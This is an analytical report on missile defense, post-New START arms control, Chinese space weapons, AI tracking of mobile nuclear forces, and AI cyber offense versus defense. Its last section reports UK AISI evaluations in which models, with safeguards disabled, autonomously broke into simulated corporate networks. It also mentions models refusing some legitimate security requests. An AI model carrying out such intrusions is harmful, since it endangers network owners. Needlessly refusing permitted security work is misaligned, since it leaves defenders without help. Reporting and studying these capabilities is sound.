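In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defense of the whole United States against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, would link existing sensors and interceptors with new interceptors in orbit. The order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. A rival's planners have to consider both capabilities together, because even a modest shield can stop the remaining missiles if most of the arsenal has been destroyed on the ground.

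The Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly like the one the president ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon's figure is $185 billion over ten years, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has called the outside estimates false. But according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026), the CBO priced the president's order rather than the Pentagon's plan, which the program office had refused to discuss with it. Both figures could therefore be roughly right, in which case the Pentagon is building much less than the president ordered.

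Most of the difference comes from the interceptors in orbit. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one launch site for only a few minutes, so a defense needs a great many satellites to keep enough within reach. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched almost together. They account for about 60 percent of the total cost, or some $70 billion for each missile. Drag from the upper atmosphere could bring the satellites down within about five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the United States would have to build the constellation about four times over 20 years. A rival can add a missile for a few hundred million dollars at most. On these figures the offense-defense ratio *r* is below 0.01, though it would be higher if a rival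 launched its missiles at different times or from widely separated places.

In September 2026 Guetlein described narrower goals. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the program now gives priority to defending against a "coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders, and an attack by a smaller state such as North Korea. A first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing equipment. A second, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. The Pentagon is still pursuing interceptors in orbit. Twelve companies are competing for $3.2 billion in prizes to develop them, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

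It is uncertain whether Congress will pay for all this. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that in November a Republican-led committee cut the administration's $17 billion request, although the program's deputy director said work was continuing with earlier funds. If Lamb and Grego are right that countries respond to their rivals' ambitions, rivals could respond to plans for a national shield even if the United States ends up with a much smaller one.

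### The case for a small shield

Many supporters of missile defense want it for cases in which the threat of retaliation is useless or hard to believe, and do not expect it to stop a full Russian attack.

One such case is an accident, since no threat can deter a launch that nobody intended. A companion article by Lamb and Grego in War on the Rocks estimates that a single missile launched by mistake could carry five to ten warheads. With 40 interceptors and a 50 percent success rate, the defender could fire eight at each of five warheads and have a 98 percent chance of stopping them all. Against ten warheads, it could fire four at each and have a 52 percent chance. A defense with those odds might save several cities. But the calculation assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. If the same decoy diverts all of them, firing more helps little.

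A missile shield can also deter a small attack meant to frighten the United States out of a war. A rival fighting over Taiwan or the Baltic states might fire a few missiles and threaten to fire more. An all-out American reply would invite the destruction of American cities, so the rival might doubt that the United States would launch one. If a shield could probably stop a few missiles, the rival would have to launch many, which would make massive retaliation much more believable. This is deterrence by denial, and it works even if the shield would fail against a full attack.

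Missile defense can also make it easier for a government to hold off on a preemptive strike. In June 2006, when North Korea was preparing to test a long-range missile, the former defense officials William Perry and Ashton Carter urged the United States to destroy it on its launch pad. The Bush administration refused and put its new interceptors on alert instead. The missile failed soon after launch. A president without missile defenses might have found their advice harder to reject. Missile defense may also affect allies such as South Korea. If North Korea cannot easily destroy an American city in retaliation, they may find an American promise to fight for them more believable and have less reason to build their own bomb.

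Protecting leaders and command posts also makes a surprise attack less likely to kill the people who would order retaliation, so a rival gains less by striking first, a justification Schelling would have recognized. Interceptors that guard only command posts and missile fields therefore strengthen second-strike capability without protecting American cities from retaliation for an American attack. The ABM Treaty allowed such defenses. Interceptors in orbit are different because any that could protect Washington from a missile could also protect the rest of the country from it.

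### The case against it

Lamb and Grego doubt that even a small shield would work. A missile's engines burn for less than three minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for 30 to 45 minutes, possibly among dozens of decoys. Once they reenter the atmosphere, a defense has about 30 seconds to stop them, so it can protect only small areas. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades, yet in their judgment it has never shown that it can intercept even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions it should expect in a nuclear attack. The tests were few and scripted, and they did not include realistic decoys.

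A small missile defense system may also be unable to stop a limited attack. Estimates put a limited coercive strike by Russia or China at a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and an unauthorized launch by one Russian submarine at 16 missiles with about 100. Forty interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying a warhead, would let about 40 of the 60 through. Supporters therefore want interceptors in orbit, which could hit the dozen missiles before they release their warheads, when there are only 12 targets.

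Using interceptors in orbit would leave the defender less than three minutes to detect a launch, decide that it was an attack and hit the missile. Lamb and Grego expect this to make crises faster, more automated and more prone to error. A space launch or a missile test might look like an attack, and the defender would have little time to check. Lamb and Grego would cancel the interceptors and work on risk reduction and arms control instead.

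Their two main arguments, that the shield would fail and that it frightens rivals, can both hold. As the damage limitation example shows, a cautious rival plans for the shield to work, while a cautious owner plans for it to fail. The CBO was less certain about the result. Its report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, called the strategic consequences "unclear" because they depend on how adversaries see the system and respond to it.

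The arms-race objection is weaker against a shield that stays small, because Russia could easily overwhelm it. But it is hard to convince Russia that the shield will stay small. Although Guetlein's goals are narrower than those in the president's order, the order still stands, and a later administration could expand whatever this one builds. The 1972 treaty addressed this problem by capping the number of interceptors and banning the technologies that would have made the cap easy to exceed.

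### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for inspections, but Russia had stopped taking part in them before the treaty expired. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. He added that Russia would watch American plans to put interceptors in space, which he said could undo the arrangement.

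Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no formal or informal agreement was in place. A source in the Russian foreign ministry told the paper that the two governments were not in contact on the subject.

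Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does, and it blames Washington for the lapse. Gennady Gatilov, its UN envoy in Geneva, said in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) that Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway" capability, apparently meaning the stored warheads it could put back on its missiles. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told Kommersant in August that he had no information that the United States had exceeded the limits, but that he saw many signs it was preparing to expand its forces. Congress had already set aside money in 2025 to reopen submarine missile tubes that the treaty had closed. Russia could also quickly add warheads to its existing missiles.

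No public count covers the months since the treaty ended. *Рекорд за 9 років*, a Ukrainian news report from UNIAN, gives estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) for January 2026. Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads, up from 1,588 in 2022, and the United States had about 1,770. These totals exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 but do not show a violation, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The Russian increase happened while the limits were still in force.

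Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first, since each has more than 5,000 warheads and China has a little over 600.

### Shiyan-33 and weapons in orbit

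In late October 2026, China tested a weapon in space. The Pentagon said it was aware of a Chinese space weapon test but gave no technical details. On December 5, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he had seen China use a "space-based payload" for air and missile defense and try to mask it with a launch from the surface, according to Arab News' *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says*.

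Three unnamed people told Reuters that a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, carried by The Straits Times). Reuters could not find out whether the projectile hit. Unnamed officials gave The New York Times a similar account. China says that the satellite conducts experiments on the space environment, and its embassy in Washington said it knew nothing of a weapons test.

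Public tracking data and photographs are consistent with the account but don't prove it. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, notes that Shiyan-33's path lined up with a reported missile test on October 31, but nobody has confirmed a connection. Photographs taken from other satellites show steerable thrusters that make Shiyan-33 highly maneuverable. They show no launcher, though an interceptor for use in space need not look like a missile.

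Two of the three Reuters sources said US officials also saw the weapon as a threat to American satellites. An interceptor built for missiles can also hit a satellite, as the US Navy's 2008 shot showed. Satellites are generally easier targets because their orbits are predictable days ahead. American forces depend on them for communications, navigation, surveillance and warning of missile launches. A weapon that could destroy the warning satellites would help an attacker even if it never stopped a missile.

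If the United States and China each put hundreds of interceptors in orbit, each side's interceptors could probably shoot at the other's. Like Schelling's two gunfighters, each side would have a reason to fire first, because doing so might destroy the other's shield and expose its warning satellites. Ground-based interceptors in Alaska do not create this problem, because Chinese interceptors cannot reach them.

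In September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged for the first time that the United States also has weapons in orbit, but he did not say what they were. After the Chinese test, he said that Washington had long held back but that "it just becomes irresponsible" not to do what self-defense requires, according to Republic World's *China Tests Space-Based Weapon To Intercept Ground-Launched Missile*. Chinese officials could make the same argument for responding to Golden Dome.

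No treaty prohibits either program. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not most other weapons. China and Russia have proposed a ban on placing any weapons in orbit. The United States objects that nobody could verify compliance and that the ban would not adequately cover ground-based anti-satellite weapons, as Common Dreams (2026) reports. Both objections have merit, since Shiyan-33 shows how hard it is to tell a weapon from a research satellite, and China has ground-based anti-satellite weapons.

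### Would the build-ups have happened anyway?

Missile defense has probably affected the kind of weapons Russia builds more than the number. Burevestnik and Poseidon are slow, difficult and expensive ways to deliver a warhead, and they make little sense unless Russia fears that ordinary missiles may one day fail to get through. But Russia's arsenal kept shrinking for years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. Sarmat replaces a Soviet missile that was wearing out and needed a successor anyway. Avangard grew out of a Soviet project of the 1980s, so if it was a response to missile defense, it was originally a response to Reagan's program. The recent rise in deployed warheads began in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, five years after the number of American interceptors reached 44. Putin also had reason to blame Washington for programs he wanted for prestige.

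China had more cause for alarm. In 2002 it had only about 20 missiles able to reach all of the United States, each with one warhead. If a first strike had left five, 40 interceptors would have had a 98 percent chance of stopping every one, on the same assumptions as in the accident case. This gave Chinese planners a strong reason to want more missiles, decoys and several warheads on each missile. But the largest expansion came nearly twenty years later. SIPRI counted 320 Chinese warheads in 2020 and about 620 in 2026, and in 2021 researchers found some 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs. The delay suggests that something else mattered too, such as more money, a possible war over Taiwan or Xi's ambition for a military equal to the American one.

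China's 620 warheads could be a cautious response to the American shield, since a state in the damage limitation example needed 500 to restore its deterrent against 40 interceptors. They could also be a step toward matching the United States. The size of the arsenal is not yet enough to tell which, but building well past what China needs for retaliation would suggest the second.

China's defenses are harder to explain as a reaction to Golden Dome. The Washington Times' *China conducts new missile defense test* lists Chinese tests of ground-based interceptors going back to 2010, while Beijing was denouncing American defenses as destabilizing. Shiyan-33 reached orbit only 14 months after Trump's order, and a weapon of that kind usually takes longer to develop. China probably wanted interceptors in space before the United States announced its own, though Golden Dome may have sped up the work.

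If the United States offered to limit Golden Dome, other states' responses would help show how much of the competition comes from fear of the system. A state expanding its arsenal mainly to get past the shield should be willing to give up some missiles in return. Washington would learn much less if a state agreed only to limits on defenses, since the Soviet Union accepted such limits in 1972 and then added warheads for another fifteen years.

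## Could AI make hidden nuclear forces easy to find?

A missile shield is most useful to a state that has already destroyed most of its rival's weapons in a first strike. Silos are easy to target because they never move and are visible to satellites. Missiles on trucks and submarines are harder to destroy because the attacker has to find them first. AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data, so it could weaken their main protection, which is being hard to find.

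### How launchers and submarines hide

Russia and China both have road-mobile launchers, which are very large trucks that each carry and fire a missile. The crew can park in a tunnel, under a bridge or beneath netting, then make a short drive to another hiding place. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in Foreign Affairs in 2025. In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they said an attacker has to find every launcher deep inside enemy territory and destroy them all at almost the same moment, while the owner does everything possible to interfere.

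Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. But only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are also very quiet compared with the sea around them. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could ruin an attack.

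AI could help find nuclear forces on land because satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries pictures for training software to recognize them. At sea, AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar. The magnetic detectors sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the radar might pick up a submarine's faint wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also describes satellites that send laser pulses into the water. In clear weather, some of these might detect a submarine as deep as 200 meters. Satellites would see submarines only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow them.

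### From a sighting to a strike

To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it and hit it before it gets away. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* describes one method of detection, a radar that displays every vehicle moving above a set speed. But the display includes ordinary trucks, and launchers disappear from it when they stop. Detecting moving vehicles by radar is harder from orbit. The aviation publication ATW reports that earlier attempts by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, failed because of this difficulty, but that the office has since developed a classified prototype with the Space Force.

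Each delay gives the launcher time to move. If satellites pass overhead every 30 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel 20 kilometers and enter a tunnel between passes. Delays after a sighting matter just as much. In the example below, the launcher drives at the same speed in an unknown direction, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers.

| | Human analysts | AI analysts | AI analysts, with weapons that can change course |
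| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying the launcher | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Deciding and aiming | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Missile flight | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Age of the last sighting used for aiming | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Distance the launcher may have moved | 37 km | 13 km | 3 km |
| Warheads needed per launcher | 150 | 20 | 2 |

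The number of warheads needed to destroy a launcher is the area it could have reached divided by the area one warhead covers, so the number grows with the square of the delay. Roads would reduce the number by limiting where the launcher can go. Against 100 launchers, the attacker would need 15,000 warheads with human analysts, 2,000 with AI analysts and 200 with weapons that can change course. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads.

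Most of the improvement from AI comes from faster identification. After that, most of the time is taken up by the missile's flight, which faster analysis can't shorten. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a paper on weapons that approach through a partial orbit, puts the flight of an ordinary intercontinental missile at 30 to 35 minutes. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire from close by on a low path and cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes. The attacker could also keep watching the launcher and correct the weapon's aim in flight, but this would require warheads that can maneuver or aircraft already near the target. The launcher's owner has an easy counter, because doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to cover.

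### How many would survive?

Suppose an attacker has a 0.95 probability of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and success against one does not affect its chances against the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. If the probability rises to 0.99, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.999 for each.

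These figures cover the whole sequence from detection to strike, so each step has to succeed more often than the sequence as a whole. If detection, identification, tracking and striking each succeed 95 percent of the time, about 19 of every 100 launchers survive.

As with interceptors, the successes of individual strikes are probably not independent, and assuming they are can mislead either side. All the attacker's strikes may depend on the same satellites, communications and software for recognizing launchers. If there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of camouflage fools the software everywhere, the chance of destroying all the launchers cannot exceed 90 percent, however good the sensors are. If each launcher is destroyed with a probability of 0.999 when the software works, the chance of destroying them all is about 81 percent.

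The owner can have a shared failure too. Suppose all the launchers use one radio network, and there is an even chance that the attacker has broken into it. If the attacker has, it destroys each launcher with probability 0.999. If not, the probability is 0.901. The average is still 0.95, so five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now 45 percent instead of 0.6 percent. A state that counts only the average number of survivors would miss this danger. It can protect itself by keeping different kinds of weapons with separate communications, which is one reason the United States has silos, submarines and bombers.

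### Earlier warnings

American officials were interested in using AI to find hidden nuclear forces long before it worked well. In the late 1980s the United States funded the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which aimed to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles, but the AI of the time was not capable enough. The RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the project as one part of a planned set of systems that could have severely threatened the Soviet arsenal.

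In 2017 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that nuclear forces were becoming easier to destroy even without a breakthrough in AI, an argument they summarized in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If an attacker fired two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead hit or missed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two in 2017.

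Their evidence about hidden forces was less dramatic. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States had gained better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster ways to send data to commanders. Lieber and Press still called finding mobile forces a major challenge. They also pointed out that submarines had been vulnerable before. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

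Winter-Levy draws a more reassuring lesson from that period. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. The US Navy tracked them well for a time, but never well enough for a disarming strike. Both accounts can be right, because the Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles in silos. It later made its submarines quieter and kept many of them in protected waters near home.

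Lieber and Press concluded that cutting arsenals could be dangerous because it leaves fewer targets for increasingly capable weapons. They thought restraint would do little good, since an ordinary war requires much the same sensors and precise missiles as an attack on nuclear forces. They are probably right that the United States will not give up radar satellites, but a state can refrain from activities useful mainly against nuclear forces, such as constantly trailing missile submarines. They also believed that powerful states could still protect their arsenals, so their warning is most serious for states with small arsenals.

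Geist and Lohn's paper drew on three workshops held in 2017 to discuss how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI systems that produce realistic fakes, disagreed because it thought almost any system that learns from data can be fooled. Some participants also doubted that an attacker could ever get enough good data.

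AI has improved greatly since 2017, so it is much harder to argue that software will be too weak for the task. But missing data is still a problem, because even a better program cannot identify a launcher that no sensor has seen. Geist and Lohn's most important warning is that a tracking system only has to look capable to frighten a rival, which is true however good the software gets. A system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that works, because a rival that expects it to be complete soon still has weapons it can use and a reason to act quickly.

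### The current debate

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that even superhuman AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps all working at once, and the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions. Nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success, especially given the risk of shared failures, because simulations leave out faults that their designers don't know about. The victim could also preserve its ability to retaliate by moving submarines into large lakes, where enemy navies could not follow, or by hiding weapons on the seabed.

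Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion. They think making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and most current drones have short endurance. Some sensors would have to sit in hostile waters, where the other side could sabotage them. They cite an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. They are less confident about what would happen if AI improved so quickly that other countries had no time to adapt.

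Pimpale thinks the obstacles are mostly financial. He expects AI to make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in numbers that are unaffordable today, while its rival still paid the old prices for submarines and launchers.

His cost figures support a smaller reduction. At two space-launch companies, he puts production at 31 to 51 percent of spending, with the rest going to research, engineering and administration. If AI eliminated all the other costs, the total would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale gives a reason to think some of it could. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although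 its parts may cost only a few thousand, because most of the price comes from design and testing. But netting and decoy trucks are cheap too, so the tracking state's cost advantage may not be decisive.

Both sides would need time to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. AI might help a rival find weaknesses much faster than shipyards can fix them. But the state doing the tracking also has to build equipment, and the first satellite in the radar constellation that Pimpale describes is not due to launch until 2028. A state with launchers can probably put up netting and decoys before its rival can launch a full constellation.

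The skeptics have a strong case that no sensible government would start a nuclear war out of the blue because its software seemed to have found every enemy launcher. In a crisis, though, a leader who expects the enemy to attack anyway may prefer a strike that leaves the enemy five launchers to waiting for an attack from 100. Fearon thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely and worries more about this kind of reciprocal fear. Better tracking could therefore be dangerous well before it offers any prospect of winning without retaliation.

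### Decoys and deception

AI can also help the side that is hiding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report proposes "fog of war machines", which are AI systems that plan deception. They could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time real movements to gaps in satellite coverage. They might also reveal a few real forces on purpose, so an enemy could not assume everything it saw was fake.

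Decoys force an attacker to choose between missing launchers and wasting weapons. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys. If the attacker's software recognizes 95 percent of the launchers but mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for launchers, it produces a list of 185 targets and misses five launchers. If the attacker sets the software to accept weaker evidence, it might recognize 99 percent of the launchers but mistake 40 percent of the decoys for launchers. The list would then grow to 459 targets and still omit one launcher.

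The owner of hidden forces can also interfere with how an enemy's AI learns to find them. War on the Rocks describes how a military might mix computer-generated fakes into its genuine signals, so that the AI has few reliable examples. The military could also parade launchers that look different from the ones it would use in a war. Edward Geist, Lohn's co-author, came to argue for reasons like these that AI could strengthen nuclear deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with the concern of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming strike.

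The RAND report also points out that combining data from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that is both fast and always exact. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems and an attacker may not need a perfect one. The stronger argument is that no amount of computing can supply information the sensors never collected.

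Deception also has limits for the hider, because it works best when the hider knows what the enemy's software looks for, and that software is secret. Neither side can test its methods against the other's. The resulting uncertainty may stop an attacker from striking deliberately, but it may also leave the owner of the launchers feeling insecure, which could drive an arms race.

Some countermeasures would make a crisis worse. A state could jam its rival's satellites or shoot them down, then move its launchers while the rival could not see them. Participants in Geist and Lohn's third workshop thought attacking the sensors and communications might work better than trying to defeat the AI itself. But a state that suddenly loses its satellites may conclude it is about to be attacked, even if its rival was only trying to protect its own missiles.

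### More warheads and launch on warning

A state can respond to better tracking as it would to better interceptors, by building more weapons. If it needs 20 launchers to survive an attack, it must have 100 when the attacker can destroy 80 percent of them and 400 when the attacker can destroy 95 percent.

A state can also plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. It then matters much less whether the enemy has found its missiles. However, leaders would have very little time. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* explains that American early-warning teams have about four minutes to report how confident they are that an attack is real. The president must then be briefed and decide, and the order must reach the crews before the warheads land. If submarines fire from nearby, there may be only ten minutes for all of this.

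Warning systems make mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that several American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. A government that feared losing its hidden forces would have more reason to act on such a warning.

### Preparing for a capability that does not exist yet

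Nuclear forces take so long to build, and stay in service for so long, that planners have to prepare for what rivals may be able to do decades from now. Suppose a planner has 100 launchers and needs 20 to survive an attack. The planner sees an 80 percent chance that tracking will stay poor, so that an attack would destroy only 20 percent of the launchers, and a 20 percent chance that it will improve enough for an attack to destroy 90 percent. Eighty launchers would survive in the first case but only ten in the second, so a cautious planner doubles the force to 200. A rival who sees 200 launchers has good reason to wonder what they are for, because 160 would survive if tracking stayed poor, eight times as many as the planner needs.

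Many writers on AI and nuclear weapons make a version of this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* holds that beliefs about technical progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the nuclear risks countries will take. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, says that even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, fear of one could lead a state to attack its rival's AI program. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect states to take dangerous steps to preserve their ability to retaliate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified fears could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

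There is some evidence that Russian planners think this way. Geist and Lohn report that around 2000, Moscow expected mobile missiles to keep its forces safe and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. Growing worry about American threats to the mobile missiles seems to have changed that plan. Russia invested in Sarmat, a large silo-based missile, and leaned toward launching during an attack instead of waiting it out. Sarmat carries many warheads, so it is useful for a first strike and also a tempting target for one. If Geist and Lohn are right, Russia's fear for its hidden missiles led it to a more dangerous kind of weapon. But they inferred this partly from arguments in the Russian military press, and Russia needed a new silo-based missile anyway.

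The evidence about China is thinner. Geist and Lohn say Russia and China both appear to believe the United States is trying to use AI against their nuclear forces, but they give much less detail about Chinese thinking. In 2020 the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang published calculations suggesting that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. His work shows that Chinese experts study the problem, but not that AI drove the government's decisions. The roughly 300 silos that researchers found in 2021 are consistent with a fear that China's nuclear forces could be found. A state that no longer trusts its missile trucks to stay hidden might build many visible silos and plan to fire on warning. The Pentagon says China is working toward the ability to do so. But the silos are also consistent with other possible motives for China's build-up.

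American missile-tracking technology may alarm Russia and China whatever the United States intends toward them. Geist and Lohn note that the United States wants to track the mobile missiles of smaller nuclear powers, and that Russia and China fear the same technology could become a threat to their own. The United States has good reason to want to find North Korea's launchers before they fire. But radar satellites that can search North Korea can also pass over China several times a day, and Chinese planners have no way to confirm that the software isn't being used to search there too.

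## Do AI cyber tools and drones favor the attacker or the defender?

Nobody knows how well AI would find hidden nuclear missiles, because no state has attempted a disarming strike. Computer security and drone warfare offer better evidence of how AI affects attack and defense, because hackers, software companies and armies already use AI there. In both fields, the danger to rivals depends on whether attacking is cheaper than defending and on whether other states can tell attack from defense.

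### One search, two uses

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take control of the computer. Someone who finds such a flaw can tell the program's maker, who then writes a fix and sends it to users, or can write an exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to break in. The search is the same either way, and defenders often write exploits too, because that is the surest way to show that a flaw is real. According to *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, attackers with AI can use newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale, while defenders can use it to check their own code before releasing it.

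Even a software fix can help attackers, who can compare the program before and after the update, work out what flaw it fixed, and attack people who haven't installed the update.

AI companies also have trouble telling defensive uses from offensive ones. Their models refuse many requests that look like hacking, including some from people doing legitimate security work. In August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It vetted the users because it could not tell from the requests alone which were defensive. A foreign government can't check that vetting, and would probably assume that American intelligence agencies can get the same help.

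States also break into each other's networks to defend their own, as the political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). To stop a rival's hackers, it helps to know which tools they use and whom they plan to attack, and that information is on the hackers' own computers. Documents Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency broke into computers that Chinese military hackers were using and used what it learned to protect American networks.

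The victim of such an intrusion has little reason to see it as defensive. An intruder who can copy files can often delete them too, so the victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for sabotage. Breaking into a well-protected network can also take months, so an attacker may have to start long before a war. Buchanan concluded that governments have good reason to fear the worst when they find an intruder, and that they may respond with intrusions of their own.

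The choice of target gives some clue to the purpose of a hack. By the test Jervis used for tanks, breaking into a rival's hacking unit can be defensive, because there would be no reason to do it if the rival had no hackers. Breaking into a water company is much harder to explain as defense. Since 2023, the United States has accused China of hacking into American power, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this.

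### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

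On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved this cybersecurity simulation in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a way in, and no human helped. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

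| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from hacking. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any passwords. The network was harder to attack than most in other ways, because it had no careless employees to trick and no forgotten old machines.

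Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

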